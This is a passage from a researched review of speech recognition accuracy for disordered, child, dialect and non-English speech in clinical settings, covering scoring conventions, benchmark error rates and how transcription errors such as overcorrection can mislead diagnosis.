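Under the rule, a competitor can build either a clean or a verbatim system without penalty. In the example of the boy and the cookie, a complete verbatim transcript and a perfectly clean one would both score 0%. A transcript that dropped only the two fragments would have an error rate of 18% against the verbatim reference and 50% against the clean one, and its score under the rule would be 18%.

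Scoring each utterance against whichever reference gives the lower word error rate (WER) avoids penalizing a legitimate transcription style, but it doesn't show clinicians whether the software keeps disfluencies. The software can keep a patient's repetitions in one answer, delete them in another, and still get a perfect score. The winning system had a WER of 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for an unmodified Whisper model, but neither figure measures how many disfluencies the system kept. Both figures are also probably lower than they would be with a single reference, because the rule always uses the more favorable one.

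Zheng and colleagues checked whether each system's transcripts were closer to the clean or the verbatim reference. For unmodified Whisper, 11.9% of the transcripts were closer to the clean reference and 3.5% to the verbatim one. The other 84.7% fitted both equally well, often because the speaker had not been disfluent. Only three of the 29 best systems from the competing teams tended towards verbatim transcripts on both of the competition's measures.

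The competition's scoring rule gave the teams no reason to prefer clean text, so the preference probably came from the recognisers they started with and the transcripts they trained on, as Zheng and colleagues also suggest. If so, a neutral scoring rule is not enough to produce verbatim systems, and organisers would have to ask for them.

The project has kept the rule for its second competition, part of the 2026 programme of the machine learning conference NeurIPS (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). The main measure is now the character error rate, which the organisers consider closer to human judgement and more sensitive to how people with dysarthria pronounce words. The project has also adapted its normaliser from Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard. If the adapted version still deletes fillers, the verbatim reference will no longer be fully verbatim when systems are scored against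 it.

### When each score misleads

A verbatim score can make a good recogniser look bad for dictation or clinical notes. Canary's error rate on stuttered speech was 8.1 points higher against the verbatim reference than against the clean one, but someone dictating an email would hardly notice most of the difference. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) warns of the same problem with language learners, who hesitate often. Measured accuracy falls sharply if the reference includes hesitations that the recogniser is designed to leave out.

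For a speech assessment, WER measured against a clean transcript can be useless, because a recogniser that deletes every disfluency can still get a perfect score. Verbatim WER is more informative, but it can also be low when the recogniser misses disfluencies. If one word in ten is a disfluency, a recogniser that drops all of them and gets everything else right has a verbatim WER of only 10%. Whisper came close to this in Wagner and colleagues' test, with a verbatim WER of 10.9% but an F1 score of only 12% for disfluencies on the same recordings. A clinic that intends to count disfluencies needs a separate score for them.

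Fillers can carry information that later software needs. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) tested programs that label the function of each utterance, such as asking a question or agreeing. Heavy normalisation, which went well beyond removing fillers, lowered the programs' scores in all 75 comparisons. Removing fillers alone lowered scores on two of the three collections and had mixed effects on the third, a set of telephone calls called Switchboard. The study did not use clinical speech, but its results suggest that testers should not assume fillers are noise.

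Verbatim references can also be inaccurate, because human transcribers miss disfluencies too. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) compared two human transcripts of the same Switchboard calls and found that they differed in about 5% of words. The later, more careful transcript contained roughly 2.5 times as many word fragments. Differences of a point or two between verbatim scores therefore mean little unless someone has checked the reference against the audio.

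Toyin and colleagues recommend that researchers state which kind of transcript they want a system to produce and score the system against a reference of the same kind. Clinical buyers also need to know which normaliser was used and how the product was configured. Microsoft's newest recogniser has a "clean" setting that removes fillers, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model*. A score obtained with that setting on would not apply to a speech-language pathologist who turned it off.

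## Whose speech is transcribed worse

Speech recognisers make more errors on people with speech and language disorders, on young children, and on speakers of dialects and languages that are scarce in their training data. The difference can be small for mild disorders, but every commercial service in a September 2025 test got more than half the words wrong for severe dysarthria.

### Aphasia

In October 2023, Mei and colleagues tested six commercial services on speech from 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it. The speakers described pictures, retold stories and answered an interviewer's questions. On average, the services got 15% of words wrong for people with aphasia and 7% for the others. Microsoft had the highest error rates (17% and 9%) and Rev AI the lowest (12% and 6%). These figures come from heavily cleaned text, so missing fillers and repetitions do not explain the gap.

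The average error rate was 13% for fluent aphasia and 21% for non-fluent aphasia. It varied even more between specific types.

| Group | Typical speech | Speakers | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | Ordinary | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic | Fluent, with trouble finding words | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | Fluent, with sound errors and trouble repeating | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, with wrong or made-up words | 19 | 17.8% |
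| Broca's | Short, effortful phrases | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global | Very little speech | 12 | 30.5% |

People with global aphasia barely affect the 15% average, because they supplied only 97 of the 4,342 recordings and said little in each. A service could get almost all of their speech wrong and still have a good average. Whisper ranked third of the six services on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia, so a clinic that chose by the average could pick the wrong service for its most impaired patients. The 30.5% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 people.

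The two groups also differed in ways other than aphasia, so the researchers used a regression to control for age, gender, race, education, background noise, the length of the recording, the number of words, the share of the recording without a voice, and the service. With these held constant, aphasia added 6.6 percentage points to the WER.

That figure probably understates the effect of the condition, because long pauses are often a symptom of aphasia. In the same regression, going from no voiceless time to a recording with no voice at all would add 23.2 points. For the voiceless shares given earlier (30% with aphasia, 18% without), that works out at:

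0.232 × (30 − 18) = 2.8 percentage points

The regression counts those 2.8 points as an effect of pauses and leaves them out of the 6.6.

The audit also left out some of the hardest speech, excluding recordings with fewer than four words and those with words that ordinary spelling cannot represent. Other tests have found higher error rates, including one of about 37% for continuous aphasic speech, cited in the systematic review *Exploring the Effectiveness of Technology‐Based Interventions in Aphasia Rehabilitation*. Naming tests are harder still to transcribe, according to *CLAP-Based Automatic Word Naming Recognition in Post-Stroke Aphasia* (2026), because a single word gives the recogniser no context.

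### Dysarthria

Alsayegh and Masood tested eight services on 17 and 18 September 2025, using 732 recordings from the eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria. Five of the speakers had cerebral palsy and three had ALS.

| Severity | Speakers | Lowest WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
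| Severe | 4 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

GPT-4o and Gemini, which are language models that take sound as well as text (audio-language models), did no better than ordinary recognisers on severe dysarthria, although they might be expected to work out unclear words from the meaning of a sentence. GPT-4o sometimes transcribed severely dysarthric speech in a language other than English. Telling it to produce a verbatim English transcript cut its error rate on this speech from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly by preventing transcripts in other languages. Similar instructions did not consistently help the Gemini models.

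Error rates can differ widely even among speakers with severe dysarthria. Averaged over the eight services, the rate was 49% for one such speaker and 78% for another. The cause of the dysarthria also matters, since some diseases tend to impair speech more than others. In *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease*, the error rate was 37.9% for people with multiple system atrophy, a degenerative brain disease that often causes marked dysarthria, and below 15% for people with Parkinson's disease and for healthy speakers.

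A clinic usually knows a patient's diagnosis and can give it to an audio-language model along with the recording. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves transcription. The researchers used 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. With no clinical information, the best of 25 systems, Qwen3-ASR, got 13.4% of words wrong, and Whisper large-v3 got 14.4%. The researchers then gave ten audio-language models the diagnosis and clinicians' ratings of speech features such as imprecise consonants and breathiness.

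With the longer prompt, four of the ten models barely changed and five got worse. The error rate of one Gemma model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, rose by 20 percentage points. Audio Flamingo 3's error rate fell from 49.5% to about 16%, but only because it had been describing the recordings instead of transcribing them, and the longer prompt made the task clear.

To test whether the clinical details mattered, the researchers gave another patient's profile to one of the ten models, Voxtral-Small, and to a smaller model outside the ten, Gemma-4-E2B. The results were about as bad as with the right profile, and unrelated text of the same length did almost as much harm. The extra text probably made the results worse whatever its content, so adding a diagnosis to the prompt is unlikely to help with these models.

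### Children

Recognisers trained on adults do much worse on children, as *ChildVox* (2026) notes in its review of earlier tests. The size of the gap depends heavily on age and recording conditions. In the recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes that *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes, the error rate was 30% to 37% for adults and 21% to 111% for children, with the highest rates for the youngest.

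Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, tested nine recognisers on two sets of Dutch recordings. Their best system, a version of Whisper fine-tuned (trained further) on Dutch children's speech, got 5.5% of words wrong on one set and 70.4% on the other. The easier set contains quiet recordings of children aged 7 to 11, mostly reading sentences, and the researchers had fine-tuned the system on part of the same collection. The harder set contains noisier recordings of children who were still learning to read, and 88% of its items are single words. Noise is therefore only one of several possible reasons for the 65-point difference.

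Fine-tuning reduces transcription errors for younger children, but their speech is still transcribed worse than that of older children. In *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026), a study of children reading in Bambara, a language of Mali, fine-tuning cut the error rate for those under 10 from 56% to 29%, still well above the rate for older children. The under-10 figures come from only 93 recordings, and the developers tried the resulting reading app in schools only with children aged 10 or over.

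Speech disorders also make transcription harder. *Finding My Voice* (2025) reports that a Whisper-based system got 84% of words wrong for children with speech sound disorders. When the researchers used software to rebuild the recordings with clearer pronunciation, the error rate fell to 49%. They attribute much of the remaining error to the test, which uses strings of words that don't form sentences.

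*End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found much higher error rates for children than for clinicians in recorded autism assessments. Children with more severe autism symptoms had higher error rates. When symptoms were equally severe, error rates were similar for children above and below the age of eight.

### Race and dialect

In the best-known study of race and speech recognition, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found error rates nearly twice as high for African American speakers as for white speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to training data, which came mostly from speakers of standard American English, who were disproportionately white.

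Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) later found a similar pattern in home care, reported in *Decoding disparities*. They recorded nurses' visits to patients in New York and compared automatic transcripts of the patients' speech with careful verbatim ones.

| Recogniser | Median WER, White patients | Median WER, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general version | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon, medical version | 37% | 54% |
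| Whisper large-v3 | 72% | 75% |

The difference for Whisper was not statistically significant, but only because it did badly for everyone. Amazon's medical version was better at medical names such as "Tylenol" but worse overall, which the researchers attributed to its training on the language of health professionals, who talk less casually than patients.

The scored recordings came from only five Black and five white patients, so one or two people who were unusually hard to transcribe could account for much of the gap. Mei and colleagues had more speakers and found a smaller gap. In their regression, WER was 4.9 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, other things being equal. However, 34 of their 38 African American speakers had aphasia, so this result is weak evidence about African Americans without a language disorder.

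These studies do not show clearly how much the gap between groups has changed since 2020. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) measures the gap by dividing the error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served one. Calculated this way, the ratio for Amazon's general version was about 1.5 on the home visits (50% divided by 33%), compared with nearly 2 in the 2020 study. But the two ratios come from different recordings, and the ratio tends to shrink when a recogniser is inaccurate for everybody. The 2026 benchmark includes a collection in which all the speakers read the same sentences. Repeating a test like that every year would give a better answer, because differences in wording could not explain a gap between groups.

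Studies have also compared groups other than Black and white speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* describes a study in the Pacific Northwest that found the lowest error rates for white speakers, followed by African American speakers, members of the Yakama people and speakers of Chicano English. Another study it reviews found the worst results for women who spoke minority dialects.

### Language, and patients compared with doctors

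Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, tested eight recognisers on 162 psychiatric interviews from an Indian hospital. Staff had recorded the interviews on Android phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms. Across five of the systems, results varied substantially by language and by recogniser.

| Recogniser | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
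| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 19% | 35% |
| Sarvam | 34% | 39% | 54% |
| Omnilingual ASR | 59% | 44% | 77% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 47% | 72% | 99% |
| Google speech-to-text | 75% | 86% | 95% |

Whisper's Kannada transcripts were useless, mainly because they left out most of the words. Gemini, a general-purpose model, did much better on all three languages than the recogniser that Sarvam, an Indian company, designed for Indian languages. So a product's regional focus isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy.

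The researchers compared groups of speakers only for Sarvam, because it was the best system that timestamped each word. Its median error rate was 57% for patients and 50% for doctors. The difference was 11 percentage points in Hindi, 10 in Kannada and 3 in English. Patients gave shorter and more broken answers and may have switched between languages more often, while doctors used more predictable phrases. The microphone may also have favoured the doctors. Only seven doctors or therapists took part, so their individual voices strongly affect the results.

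For an ambient scribe, this means that the patient's account of the illness may contain more errors than the doctor's questions.

Education also seems to affect accuracy, but part of the difference comes from language. The error rate was 43% for patients without a degree and 38% for graduates. Graduates were much more common in the English interviews, which Sarvam transcribed best. Within the English interviews, graduates had a slightly higher error rate than patients without a degree (33% against 32%). Patients without a degree still had the higher rate in Hindi, by about 2 points, and in Kannada, by about 5.

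### Why the gaps arise

The first cause is a shortage of suitable training recordings. In *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition*, Wiafe, Ekpezu and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first public collection of impaired speech in Akan, a major language of Ghana. It contains 50 hours of recordings from people who stammer or who have cerebral palsy, a cleft palate or speech problems after a stroke. By comparison, Kumar and colleagues report that Meta trained Omnilingual ASR on more than 4.3 million hours of audio.

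The Akan project also shows how ordinary data collection can exclude disordered speech. The team's earlier phone app, built to record typical speakers, did not save recordings with more than three seconds of silence or too many fillers. These limits would have excluded many people with aphasia or a stutter, so the team removed them and raised the maximum recording length to 60 seconds.

Even so, the new collection is neither fully verbatim nor complete. Transcribers kept repetitions, stretched words and self-corrections, but finished any word the speaker had left incomplete. They also flagged recordings they could not understand, which the team removed. A recogniser trained on this collection would learn to complete broken-off words and would have no examples of the least intelligible speech.

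Moure and colleagues provide good evidence that training data affect accuracy. They fine-tuned Voxtral-Small on recordings from about four-fifths of the speakers, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until they had tested it on everyone. The error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. Because the fine-tuning recordings never included the test speakers, the gain must come from training on disordered speech in general. Gemma-4-E2B improved proportionally less, from 30.2% to 20.4%, so training data alone do not eliminate the errors.

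Long pauses also cause transcription errors. Besides the effect Mei and colleagues found in their regression, silences made Microsoft's default service stop early, which gave it an error rate of 79% before they switched to another version. Google's default model often returned nothing and had an error rate of 57%, so they used Chirp instead. A clinic that kept either default would have had far worse results than the published ones.

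A text decoder favors likely word sequences, which can cause transcription errors for speakers of a dialect as well as people with a language disorder. Zolnoori and colleagues explain that speakers of African American English may leave out "is" or "are". A decoder trained mainly on standard English may add the missing word to the transcript.

Short answers had the highest error rates in the home visits. Amazon's general version averaged 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37% on those of more than 11. The main reason was that the software often recognized the words correctly but wrongly attributed them to the nurse, which better recognition alone would not fix. Short answers also give a decoder little context, but this was a smaller factor.

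### Training on one person's speech

A recogniser can also be trained on one person's voice. *Case Report* describes a 34-year-old woman with global aphasia and severe dysarthria, 15 years after a stroke. She recorded 13 words a total of 1,120 times, and the researchers trained a small neural network on the recordings. It correctly identified 73% of the words in new recordings, while twelve rehabilitation professionals who knew her averaged 57%.

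This is a striking result for a speaker few people can understand, and 13 well-chosen words could be useful every day. But the network only had to choose among 13 words, and she had to record each one about 86 times, which many patients would find exhausting.

Newer methods need much less from the patient. Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached an error rate of about 5% after receiving only a few examples of the same person's speech. Their own fine-tuned model reached 6.7% without any recordings of the person being transcribed. The two tests used different recordings, so comparing the error rates doesn't show how much personal examples help. Still, the results suggest that training on many people with similar disorders could provide much of the benefit without requiring recordings from each patient.

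Speech recognisers trained on recordings of a person reading aloud also work less well on that person's conversation. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Speech in Individuals with Disordered Speech*, published by Google, MacDonald, Heywood and colleagues (2024) studied 27 people with various speech disorders. Both a standard recogniser and models trained on each person's voice made significantly more errors in conversation than in reading. Adding samples of conversation to the training reduced the problem. A recogniser that a patient has trained only by reading sentences aloud is therefore likely to do worse in an appointment.

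Adaptation has a drawback for speech-language pathologists. If the training transcripts contain the words a patient meant, the recogniser learns to turn that patient's usual errors into correct words. This is ideal for dictation and voice control, but it makes the transcript less useful for finding errors.

### Small samples and quiet rooms

Many of these figures come from a few people reading prompts in quiet rooms, so they may not apply to clinics. The small samples also make the exact percentages unreliable. The 1% to 2% error rates for mild dysarthria, for example, come from two speakers. TORGO has also been public for more than a decade, so some of the services may have been trained on it. The general pattern is better supported, because Moure and colleagues also found that errors rose sharply with severity in recordings from 437 people.

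Tests on read speech usually overstate how well recognisers would work in a clinic. Whisper large-v3 got 1.6% of words wrong on TORGO's mildly dysarthric speakers, but 47% wrong in the English-language psychiatric interviews in India, and its median error rate was 73% on the home visits in New York. Neither study of patients selected them for having a speech disorder. Noise, overlapping speech, accents and misidentified speakers apparently caused far more errors than mild dysarthria did in a good recording.

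The choice of recordings also makes the recognisers look more accurate. Alsayegh and Masood began with 3,154 TORGO recordings and kept 732, mainly because they excluded anything shorter than three words. They used only the head-mounted microphone and capped the error rate of each recording at 100%. Zolnoori and colleagues picked long conversations with little background noise. These choices are sensible for a controlled comparison, but they remove many of the one-word answers and noisy exchanges that are common in real appointments.

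Quiet recordings may exaggerate the relative gap between groups. A recogniser makes few errors on typical speakers in good conditions, so a speech disorder can easily double the error rate. In a noisy clinic, typical speakers have high error rates too, which may be why Whisper's results for Black and White patients were so similar and Sarvam's error rates for doctors and patients differed by only 3 points in English. Clinics will probably see more errors for everyone than the benchmarks suggest, but patients with a speech disorder won't necessarily have twice as many as other speakers.

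The best test would compare patients with and without speech disorders in the same clinic, using the same microphones. Studies of ambient scribes could do this, but *Beyond Time Saved* notes that most have covered English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. The recordings of autism assessments come closer to this test because all the children took the same kind of assessment. Error rates still rose with the severity of the children's symptoms.

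## Whether recognition errors mislead assessment and diagnosis

A faulty transcript can mislead a clinician in two opposite directions. Overcorrection hides signs of a disorder by replacing the speaker's errors with standard words. The recogniser can also create false signs of a disorder through misrecognition, when it writes an odd word where the speaker said an ordinary one. WER counts both kinds of error together, so it doesn't show which way a diagnosis might shift.

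### What vanishes from "he goed to the tore"

Suppose a seven-year-old says "he goed to the tore" and the software writes "he went to the store". The transcript keeps the meaning but loses two findings for a speech-language pathologist. "Goed" puts a regular ending on an irregular verb, which is normal at three but may point to a language disorder at seven. "Tore" drops the "s" from the "st" in "store", which may be part of a speech sound disorder.

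| What the clinician counts | Child's speech | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the utterance | 5 | 5 |
| Grammatical errors | 1 | 0 |
| Correct irregular past tenses | 0 | 1 |
| Consonants correct | 7 of 8 (88%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |

In the last row, the child's intended words are taken to be "goed" and "store", and the final "r" is counted as an American clinician would count it. Software that calculated the percentage from the transcript would find no errors and would credit the child with the consonants of "went", a word the child never said. Utterance length stays the same, so a clinician who looked only at that measure would not notice the change.

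A partial correction could be just as misleading. "He went to the tore" suggests a child with a sound problem and good grammar, while "he goed to the store" suggests the reverse. A clinician would plan different therapy from each transcript.

Misrecognition can also add errors that the speaker did not make. If a child with typical grammar says "he went to the store" and the software writes "he want to the store", the transcript shows a false tense error. Accents make such mistakes more likely. A Spanish speaker recovering from a stroke might say "sheep" with a short vowel, and if the software writes "ship", the word could be mistaken for an error caused by aphasia.

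Even an accurate transcript can mislead if the scoring ignores dialect. For example, "She coming" may be correct for a child who speaks African American English, but a program that scores the transcript against standard English would count it as an error.

### Evidence of overcorrection

Ahn, Hong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for the Diagnosis of pronunciation* that general-purpose recognisers mostly turn speech into real words and therefore can't assess mispronunciation. Fürst, Steindl and Schäfer cite this argument in *Multimodal LLMs are not all you need for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology* to support their suspicion that a language model had overcorrected children's speech.

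Ahn and colleagues recorded 137 South Korean children, aged two and a half to seven, naming pictures of 73 test words. Speech-language pathologists wrote down each word as the child pronounced it. The researchers fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 XLS-R, a CTC model from Meta, on about an hour and a half of these recordings and tested it on 30 other children. They measured the phoneme error rate, which is calculated like WER but for individual sounds instead of words.

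| Recogniser | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|
| Whisper large | 49.8% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuned XLS-R | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuned XLS-R with a language model of likely mispronunciations | 10.5% |

The contrast shows that a recogniser can learn to write what a child said instead of what the child meant. The extra language model didn't help, even though the researchers built it from errors that children typically make.

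But Ahn and colleagues did not measure overcorrection, that is, how often Whisper replaced a mispronounced word with the correct one. Whisper's 47% includes every kind of mistake. Some of the gap may come from spelling, since Korean words are not always written as they sound and Whisper produces standard Korean spelling. The fine-tuned model also had an easier task, because it had been trained on recordings of other children saying the same 73 words.

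*Towards Temporally Explainable Dysarthric Speech Clarity Assessment*, by Park, Gupta and colleagues, gives clearer examples. Six adults with mild or moderate dysarthria read two passages aloud, and a speech therapist marked 196 errors. When a speaker said "switty" for "swiftly", the recogniser wrote "fifty", and "pris" for "prism" became "prince". These are not quite overcorrections, because the software produced a real word but the wrong one. From the transcript, a therapist would see that something went wrong, but not that the speaker had left out a sound.

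Across the Whisper models, the software flagged a problem at about 64% of the places where the therapist had marked a substituted, missing or added sound or word, but at only 19% of the places marked for repetitions or for errors of rhythm, pausing or voice. When the researchers checked whether the software had found the exact error, they accepted "fifty" as a match for "switty", so their match rate of 70% is generous.

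Fürst and colleagues' own results are weaker evidence of overcorrection than they look. Their recordings come from a benchmark in *The Sound of Syntax* (Patel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), for which a speech-language pathologist helped label children's speech by disorder and symptom. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned models to transcribe these children, they used the expected words as the correct answer, whether or not the child had said them properly. If the benchmark's reference transcripts follow the same rule, overcorrection would have improved a model's score, so it couldn't explain why the language model made more errors than Whisper. One of the models had a WER of 176%, which requires many inserted words and suggests a different fault.

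Training on expected words seems likely to cause overcorrection, for the same reason that adapting a recogniser to one patient can. Patel and colleagues found that this kind of training worsened performance on tasks other than transcription. Adding an asterisk to every word in the transcript of a disordered recording reduced this effect, because it trained the model to distinguish disordered speech from typical speech.

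Prompts may have a similar effect. When the researchers showed GPT-4o models a few examples of expected transcripts, diagnosis from the resulting text got worse. They suggest that the examples pushed the models towards what the child was supposed to say. If so, a clinic that gave its recogniser the list of test words to improve accuracy could hide the speech errors it was trying to find.

### Scores that come close to a clinician's

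A transcript with errors may still give a usable score. Kim and colleagues tested the fine-tuned Korean model on 30 children aged three to seven, using two standard picture-naming tests. The model and the pathologists produced almost the same percentage of consonants correct, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98 on both tests (1 means the two sets of scores are identical).

Agreement on single sounds was lower. The model differed from the pathologists on 8% to 9% of all sounds, while two pathologists differed from each other on 5% to 6% in a sample of the same recordings. The model marked about three correctly spoken sounds per child as wrong. Although it was trained to transcribe sounds as spoken, it also missed some errors by transcribing the expected sound, such as an "l" that was missing from the Korean word for "strawberry".

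The model disagreed with the pathologists most often on the sounds that matter most, those the children said incorrectly. The published counts imply that, on one test, it disagreed on about 4% of the consonants said correctly and 30% of those said incorrectly. On the other test, the figures were 5% and 27%. The overall percentage does not show this because false alarms and missed errors partly cancel out, and a sound that the model mislabels often still counts as wrong. If a child says "t" for "s" and the model writes "d", the score is unaffected, but the pathologist would plan therapy for the wrong error.

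The model and the pathologists agreed less on severity than the correlation suggests. Kim and colleagues converted each percentage into a z score, which shows how far a child is from the average. The model's z scores differed from the pathologists' for 8 of the 30 children on one test and 2 on the other. The conditions were also favourable. Each child tried every word at least twice, the researchers picked the best recording, and they left out children whose speech was too unclear to transcribe. A full manual evaluation takes two hours or more, so a first draft from the model could be useful, but it shouldn't be the only record of a child's errors.

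Results are similar for longer speech samples. *An evaluation of expedited transcription methods for school-age children's narrative language* (Fox, Israelsen-Augenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared Google's speech recogniser with clinicians and trained transcribers typing in real time. It used 42 stories told by children aged 7 to 11 with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with learning and using language. Google's recogniser was significantly more accurate and gave more reliable scores on several standard language measures. It was no less accurate when children spoke quickly.

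The people in that comparison had no chance to replay the recording, so the result doesn't show that software matches a careful manual transcript. The researchers also judged reliability by correlation, which can hide consistent errors. If a recogniser corrected exactly half of every child's grammatical errors, its error counts would be half the true ones but still correlate perfectly with them. The children's ranking would stay the same, but some could fall on the wrong side of a diagnostic cut-off. Since all of the children had the disorder, the study couldn't test whether automatic scores distinguish them from typical children.

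### Recognition errors as a measure of intelligibility

For some purposes, a recogniser's errors can be a useful measurement, for example of intelligibility, the share of a person's words that a listener can make out. Clinicians use intelligibility to judge how much dysarthria interferes with daily life. The best way to measure it is to have strangers write down what they hear, which takes many listeners and a lot of time. If software fails on the same words as people do, its accuracy could be used in place of theirs.

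Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria*, had five recognisers and 168 adult listeners transcribe the speech of 20 children with cerebral palsy. The listeners also rated how easy the speech was to understand. The accuracy of four recognisers closely tracked that of the listeners, but Wav2Vec2's did not.

*Validity of Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children with Dysarthria* (Choi, 2025), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the scores, including those for three sizes of WhisperX, a version of Whisper.

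| Transcriber | Words recognised | Correlation with listeners' accuracy | Correlation with ease ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 39% | – | – |
| WhisperX-large | 48% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| WhisperX-medium | 46% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| WhisperX-small | 39% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Google Cloud | 30% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 6% | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The largest WhisperX model recognised 48% of the words, more than the listeners did, so a clinician who relied on that figure would overestimate how well strangers understand these children. The small model matched the human average almost exactly, which makes it better for estimating this than the more accurate large model. A software update could also raise every child's score without any change in the children, which would be a serious problem for anyone tracking progress in therapy.

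Choi suggests that the more accurate WhisperX models might suit precise records of articulation, but the result suggests the opposite. A recogniser that finds more of the intended words than listeners can is probably guessing them from context, and a record of articulation needs the sounds the child actually made.

The method also requires someone to know what the child was trying to say. The children repeated 14 set phrases after a recorded adult, so the researchers could check every transcript against the target, but ordinary conversation has no set target. Each child recorded only one session, so the study does not show whether the scores would reflect improvement over time. Still, the approach looks promising as a cheap way to compare children when the phrases and software version stay the same.

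### Diagnosing from a transcript or from sound

The least encouraging results for transcripts come from Patel and colleagues' benchmark. The version that Fürst and colleagues used has 926 recordings of 262 children. In one setup, Whisper transcribes the child's speech, and GPT-4o classifies the child as having a speech disorder or not, using the transcript and the words the child was trying to repeat. Whisper can hide a disorder by correcting the child's errors so that the transcript matches those words, or make a child seem disordered by transcribing the speech incorrectly so that the two differ.

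The score is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible label. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, as in the disfluency tests.

| System | What it works from | Disorder or not | Type of disorder | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and GPT-4o | Transcript | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | Transcript | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Sound | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
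| WavLM-large, fine-tuned | Sound | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

A score of 0.39 is very poor. Of the 926 recordings, 523 are of typical speech, so a program that labelled every child's speech typical would score about 0.36. WavLM, an audio classifier that never produces a transcript, scored 0.96.

Most of that gap probably comes from training, not from transcription. Fürst and colleagues fine-tuned WavLM on recordings from the same benchmark, while GPT-4o was not fine-tuned. Phi-4 Multimodal, which processes audio directly, was not fine-tuned either and scored 0.54. Working from audio therefore seems to help, but the models differ in too many ways to say how much. A fair test would fine-tune one classifier on transcripts and another on audio, using data from the same children.

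Patel and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.95 for an audio-language model they fine-tuned with the asterisk method, which would support the idea that training explains most of the gap. However, their conference paper gives the same score for all three tasks, which differ greatly in difficulty, and Fürst and colleagues don't include that score among the results to beat.

The audio classifier's high score came from a test set of 53 children, all from the same benchmark, so the classifier may have learned something about how the recordings were made. Fürst and colleagues added artificial noise during training to reduce that risk. Identifying the symptom was also much harder than detecting a disorder. WavLM scored 0.35 on this task and could not reliably tell a substituted sound from a missing one, a distinction a pathologist needs before choosing a treatment.

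Patel and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about transcripts from another of their tests, in which a program compares the transcript with the expected words and classifies the child as disordered if they don't match. They call this simple method highly competitive because, for most models, it scored better than asking the model directly for a diagnosis.

Their detailed results suggest otherwise. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the method was right for 45.9% of recordings and had a macro F1 of 0.315. A program that gave every recording the same label, and was right 45.9% of the time, would score:

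macro F1 = ½ × (2 × 0.459) / (1 + 0.459) = 0.315

The match is exact. Since any mismatch counts as a disorder, the method probably labelled almost every child disordered. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B was right 74% of the time, apparently on a different mix of recordings, but its macro F1 of 0.43 is again close to the 0.42 that giving every child the same label would produce. These scores seem to reflect how rarely the recogniser gets a child's words exactly right more than any ability to diagnose disorders.

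Every model was close to guessing, so the weak link between transcription and diagnosis also does little to support the researchers' broader claim that good transcription is neither necessary nor sufficient for diagnosis. They make this claim in a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, partly because Qwen2.5-Omni-3B transcribed badly but classified relatively well. They suggest that the model used cues in the sound that a transcript leaves out. That may be true, but its best accuracy at detecting a disorder was only 56%.

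False alarms were even more common in Taiwanese and Cantonese than in English. In a preliminary test, Patel and colleagues gave the models recordings of typically developing children who spoke these languages. The best model classified fewer than one in ten of the Taiwanese speakers as typical, and almost none of the Cantonese speakers. The researchers suspect that the models misclassified the languages' tones as signs of disorder. Performance did not fall as sharply in French or Dutch, which are not tonal. This fits the explanation, but the recordings also differed in other ways.

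There is less evidence on dialect. Ahn and colleagues excluded children with marked dialects, so their model's accuracy can't show how it would treat a regional pronunciation. In the dysarthria study, the therapist deliberately did not mark features of the local accent as errors. A recogniser makes no such allowance, and any accented word it misrecognised would count as the patient's error. Until someone tests these tools on typical speakers of many dialects, a clinic can't assume that a flagged word is a symptom.

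### Dementia and aphasia

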